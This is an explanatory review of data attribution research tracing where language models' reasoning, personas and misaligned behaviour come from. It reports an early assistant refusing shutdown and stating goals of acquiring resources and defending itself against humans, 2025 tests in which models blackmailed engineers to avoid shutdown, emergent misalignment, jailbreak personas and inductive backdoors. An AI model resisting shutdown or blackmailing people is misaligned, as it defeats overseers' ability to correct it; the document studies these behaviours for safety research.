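Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two Cohere models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The models had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. To make the scores more comparable, they divided each score by the completion's information content (its negative log-probability).

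For most of the math tasks, a document that influenced a model's answer to one question tended to influence its answers to others of the same type with different numbers. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. Answers to the math questions almost never appeared there, even when they were in the 5 million documents. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 or so documents often included a formula or code for computing one.

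This is stronger evidence than the clips query, because it rests on patterns across dozens of questions instead of one or two passages. It supports the idea that models learn procedures from their training data, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of scale. The drop from 55% to 30% might mean that the larger model depends less on documents that state the answer. However, the two models shared only 16 factual questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

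Format is another possible explanation for apparently abstract matches. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false and multiple choice, and compared the resulting gradients. Different tasks in the same format had an adjusted similarity of about 0.4, compared with about zero for the same task in two quite different formats. This held for models from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. If influence functions behave the same way, a worked trigonometry problem might rank highly for the clips query because it is laid out in steps rather than because the model learned arithmetic from it.

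That worry is reasonable but probably overstated for the 2023 results. Kim and colleagues compared fine-tuning examples without curvature correction, and they note that the influence of pretraining documents is a separate question. The slope results are also somewhat reassuring, since code looks nothing like a solution written in words. Still, it would be worth posing the clips problem in several formats to see whether worked problems stay at the top.

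Sindlinger and colleagues found modest support for the scale trend in much smaller models. As their models and training sets grew, the top sentences for reflexives such as "himself" included fewer exact examples of the construction and more that were only related to it. Most of the method's grammatical matches were still quite literal. About 30% of the correct matches for words like "anymore" and "ever" used a different word from the query, compared with under 12% for the other three patterns.

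All these studies have to infer from a list of passages whether a model generalized. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which Grosse co-wrote, instead tested models on questions they could not answer by copying. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance between an unidentified "City 50337" and various known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometers away. Afterwards, the model could often say that the city was Paris, which country it was in, and what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning. It did much worse when it was given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and no fine-tuning, which suggests that it had identified the city during training. Other models learned the bias of a coin from individual flips, or the definition of a function from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where the researchers compared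 them, but the ability was unreliable, especially for complicated functions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this with a later finding that models can describe the behavior they are being trained to display.

The experiment did not use attribution, but it suggests a difficulty for the rule. The passages that most influenced the answer "Paris" would presumably be statements about distances that share the label "City 50337" with the question but don't mention Paris. Each would look trivial on its own, so a reader could easily mistake the answer for the shallow word matching of a small model, when the model had combined thousands of measurements to locate the city.

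## Where apparent goals and personas come from

A model's statements about itself are harder to trace than a fact or a math solution, because there is no correct answer to look for in the training data. Grosse and colleagues tried to trace three answers in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant talked like a misaligned AI. One was the refusal to consent to shutdown. In another, a user asked for a plan to produce a large number of paperclips and told the assistant to think like a superintelligent, goal-directed agent. The assistant proposed building a massive automated factory, defending it against attempts to stop production, and continuing until resources ran out. The third prompt was just "What are your goals?" The assistant replied that it wanted to become superintelligent, acquire as many resources as possible, and defend itself against threats from humans.

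The table shows one highly ranked passage for each query in the smallest and largest models.

| Query | Smallest model (810 million parameters) | Largest model (52 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | A history of Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution | A scene from the novel *2010: Odyssey Two* in which the computer HAL is sorry that the crew can't stay |
| Paperclips | The word "paper" repeated over and over | An article warning that a self-aware machine might hide its abilities until it could protect itself from people |
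| "What are your goals?" | A text about Minecraft servers, where players gather resources and defend themselves | An article arguing that a robot sent to fetch coffee would want to disable its own off switch |

For the smallest model, most passages had only words in common with the query. For the largest model, the passages for the shutdown query were largely science fiction about humanlike AI, often with some wish for self-preservation. The passages for the other two queries were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Many discussed the "paperclip maximizer," a thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips at humanity's expense.

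The second-ranked passage for the shutdown query described a man dying of thirst in a desert, face to face with a snake, and had no AI in it. In his talk, Grosse took this as a sign of "some abstract notion of survival instinct." That reading is plausible, but it depends on which words in the story carried the influence. The researchers' simpler method of dividing influence among words highlighted "he" and "well," while a more careful one highlighted "monster" and "anything to drink." The HAL scene's connection to the query is also less abstract than it looks, since the scene includes the line "I enjoy working with human beings," and the assistant had said "I enjoy living and learning."

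### Imitation or planning

Whether the model copied its words or learned something more abstract is a separate question from whether it was imitating a kind of character or working out what would serve a goal. Evidence of abstraction is therefore not evidence of planning. For example, someone who has watched a lot of courtroom dramas can improvise a closing speech without copying one or trying to win a real case.

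The evidence against copying is fairly good. Grosse and colleagues found no near-identical sentences for any of the three answers, even with the word-overlap filter. They conclude that the assistant was imitating, at a high level of abstraction, examples of such behavior and explicit descriptions of how certain kinds of agents behave.

Their case against planning is weaker, and they call it "weak evidence". They found no influential passages about complex plans, but they admit that planning learned from a great many examples might not produce any. They add that imitation already explains the results, so by Occam's razor they don't need to assume anything more sophisticated.

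The missing passages should probably count a little. Ruis and colleagues later found formulas and code near the top of the list for questions about slopes, so the method can pick up texts that teach a procedure. But calculating a slope is a narrow skill, taught in recognizable documents. People display planning in recipes, chess commentary, military history and software manuals, and it's hard to see why any one of these would stand out.

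The coffee-robot article explains that a machine would resist shutdown because it can't achieve its purpose if it is dead. A model trained on the article might learn only that machines in this sort of text resist shutdown, or it might learn the argument and be able to apply it to a new goal. The article could rank near the top in either case, so its high rank is not evidence for imitation over planning.

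Grosse mentioned better evidence for imitation in passing, at least in the paperclip case. He said the word "paperclips" is "tainted," because the assistant doesn't respond this way if you ask the same question about staplers. A system that had worked out what mass production requires should defend the stapler factory too. Grosse gave no numbers, but this change of prompt distinguishes the two explanations more clearly than the list of passages does.

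### Why an imitated goal can still matter

The analysis left out fine-tuning, so it doesn't explain why the assistant gave these answers. Grosse and colleagues describe the passages as helping to put a response in the pretrained model's "initial repertoire." They also analyzed smaller models than the one that gave the answers, so they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to it. This version of the assistant played a misaligned AI in many situations, though it often added that the behavior was unrealistic or unethical.

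A model that acts on its own words can do harm even when it is imitating a character. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from 2025 in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic now believes that this behavior originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Three years earlier, the influence search had suggested a similar explanation for the shutdown refusal. If this explanation is right, the blackmail was an example of harmful imitation.

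*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more general account, in which a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, searching the pretraining text may show where a character came from, but one has to study fine-tuning to learn why the assistant plays that character.

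Grosse said in 2023 that he expected any scheming to originate in fine-tuning, which he called "the thing we really want to ultimately understand." Anthropic also wrote in its post that its alignment methods use many supervised and reinforcement learning objectives, any of which could have surprising consequences.

Fine-tuning is also harder to analyze. Many parameter settings fit a fine-tuning dataset equally well, and the one that training reaches depends on the optimizer's tendencies. Grosse and colleagues point out that in a language model, those tendencies reflect everything the model learned in pretraining. The 2023 influence functions did not model this dependence.

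Grosse's current research follows from these problems. His stream at MATS, a program in which established researchers mentor newer ones in AI safety, works on improving influence functions and other attribution methods. It also applies them to out-of-context reasoning, as in the City 50337 experiment, and to emergent misalignment.

### Which examples cause emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it began to advocate enslaving humans and give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical, legal and career advice. Harmless versions of the same datasets don't have a comparable effect, so fine-tuning alone is not the cause. A leading explanation is that the bad examples amplify a harmful persona the model learned in pretraining.

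An ordinary influence query is poorly suited to studying a persona because it traces one particular answer. In an example from Kowal and colleagues, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, with asides about identity checks and free-speech laws. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. In Concept Influence, the researchers first find a direction v in the model's internal activity that represents a trait such as "evil." They then use the same kind of formula as before, but set f to v · a, the strength of that trait in the model's activity a as it processes a query. For the revenge question, this pointed to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

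To test Concept Influence, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and math solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained, and had another language model rate how evil the answers were. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure code dataset gave an evil score of about 1%, while training on an influential subset of it gave about 10%.

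They also tried two shortcuts. Vector Filter measures how strongly a training example activates the trait, calculated as v · a. Projection Difference takes that score and subtracts the score of the answer the model would have given anyway. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference, and 1,170 with Concept Influence.

Kowal and colleagues show that both shortcuts roughly approximate Concept Influence. Influence functions and Concept Influence estimate how the answer, or the trait's strength, would change if an example had more weight in training, while the shortcuts measure only whether an example resembles the trait in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The shortcuts worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the math mistakes, which don't look evil.

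Filtering by resemblance may be enough to clean up real data. Fine-tuning another Qwen model on a public set of human-written conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions as well as if it had been trained on all the data. Either way, someone usually has to name the trait before the search begins, and a search for one trait won't find the source of a different quirk that nobody has thought of.

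### Bad examples are not equally bad

Half the examples in those synthetic datasets were harmless, so a method could do well just by telling good from bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility by fine-tuning OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education, with no good advice mixed in. They then scored each example by its estimated effect on misaligned answers to 44 test questions.

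Training on all the career advice made about 45% of answers misaligned. The researchers then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, running each version 12 times:

- Removing a random fifth made almost no difference.
- Removing the most influential fifth, according to EK-FAC, lowered the rate to about 40%.
- Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.
- Removing the fifth that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful had no significant effect.

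This is some of the best evidence that attribution works in fine-tuning, because the researchers checked the rankings by retraining. It also bears on the criticism by Li and colleagues, who mostly assumed that the examples behind a harmful answer must themselves be harmful. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice equally, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and EK-FAC did noticeably worse. Yet EK-FAC was at least as good at choosing which examples to remove, so recognizing bad advice is evidently a different task from finding the advice that changes a model.

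Still, a model trained without the worst fifth of the data gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Even training on only the low-influence examples produced misalignment. Some of the difference may also come from how well the model learned to give bad advice, since training on only the least influential fifth lowered misalignment within the original subject from about 95% to just under 80%.

The rankings did not transfer well between models either. Filtering OLMo's data with other models' scores generally worked less well than using OLMo's own, and for career and education advice, two models' scores were sometimes negatively correlated. The researchers also could not say what made an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples for those qualities worked less well than selecting by influence.

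### From persona features back to web text

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated where models get the existing personas that fine-tuning may amplify. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on good and bad versions of medical, legal and security advice, then compared the features active in the two versions. Training on bad advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and "jailbreak" personas, the uncensored characters that users invent to get around a model's restrictions. It weakened features for refusing requests and for being an assistant.

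To test whether these features caused misalignment, the researchers amplified them one at a time in models fine-tuned only on good advice. About a fifth of the features they tried produced misalignment. The strongest, a jailbreak persona in Gemma 3, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Suppressing some features in misaligned models brought the rate close to 1%.

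They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features that had worked. The top documents included villains from fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic political blogs. This fits the 2023 results, in which fiction and opinion pieces about dangerous machines ranked high for an assistant that sounded like a dangerous machine.

However, the ranking measures only how similar the internal activity is, and Vetter and colleagues call it correlational. A villain's monologue activates a villain feature whether or not the model learned the feature from monologues. The documents also came from a substitute corpus, because the models' developers haven't published their training data. The earlier experiments show that the features affect behavior, but not that these documents produced the features.

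The researchers tested the documents by fine-tuning models on them. When they turned human-written documents into answers to made-up prompts, fine-tuning caused little misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. When a language model instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with far fewer incoherent answers. Random documents treated the same way gave 4.0% in the same model, so both the content and its form matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role instead of creating one. The weak result for human-written text doesn't show that pretraining on such text is harmless, because pretraining is very different from a short round of fine-tuning on an already trained assistant.

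Concept Influence and the persona study combine attribution and interpretability in opposite ways. Kowal and colleagues use an internal direction to ask a better question about training data, while Vetter and colleagues start from internal features and look for text that activates them. Neither quite follows Grosse's 2023 proposal to take the influential passages, find which parameters and units they change, and identify the circuits involved.

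### When no single example looks bad

All these studies use data in which a reader could find something wrong, such as a bug, a dangerous tip or a villain. Datasets that look ordinary are harder cases. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, mention a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. They built an automated search for such datasets and collected 6,575, covering eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read a sample predicted side effects correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model scored 86% on the same sample, so the data contains clues that people miss. But the search deliberately favored innocent-looking data, so these figures don't measure how often such unintended side effects occur in practice.

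*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) describes an especially difficult case. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a love of Wagner. Each fact is harmless and true of many other people, but together they led the model to adopt Hitler's persona.

An influence ranking might put the Wagner fact near the top for a hateful answer. A reader would probably take it for noise, like the elevator lawsuit that ranked high for the clips problem.

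Adding up the scores of single examples can also mislead, even if each score is perfectly accurate. Suppose the fine-tuned model answers as Hitler 90% of the time, and removing any one fact lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points, because the other 89 still identify him. The sum of the individual effects predicts that removing all 90 facts would lower the rate by 9 points, to 81%, but it would presumably fall to almost nothing. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't reveal interactions between examples.

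Kowal and colleagues suggest scoring groups of related examples instead. That would work here only if the grouping put most of the 90 facts together, but a method that sorts examples by topic might well put the love of Wagner with other facts about music.
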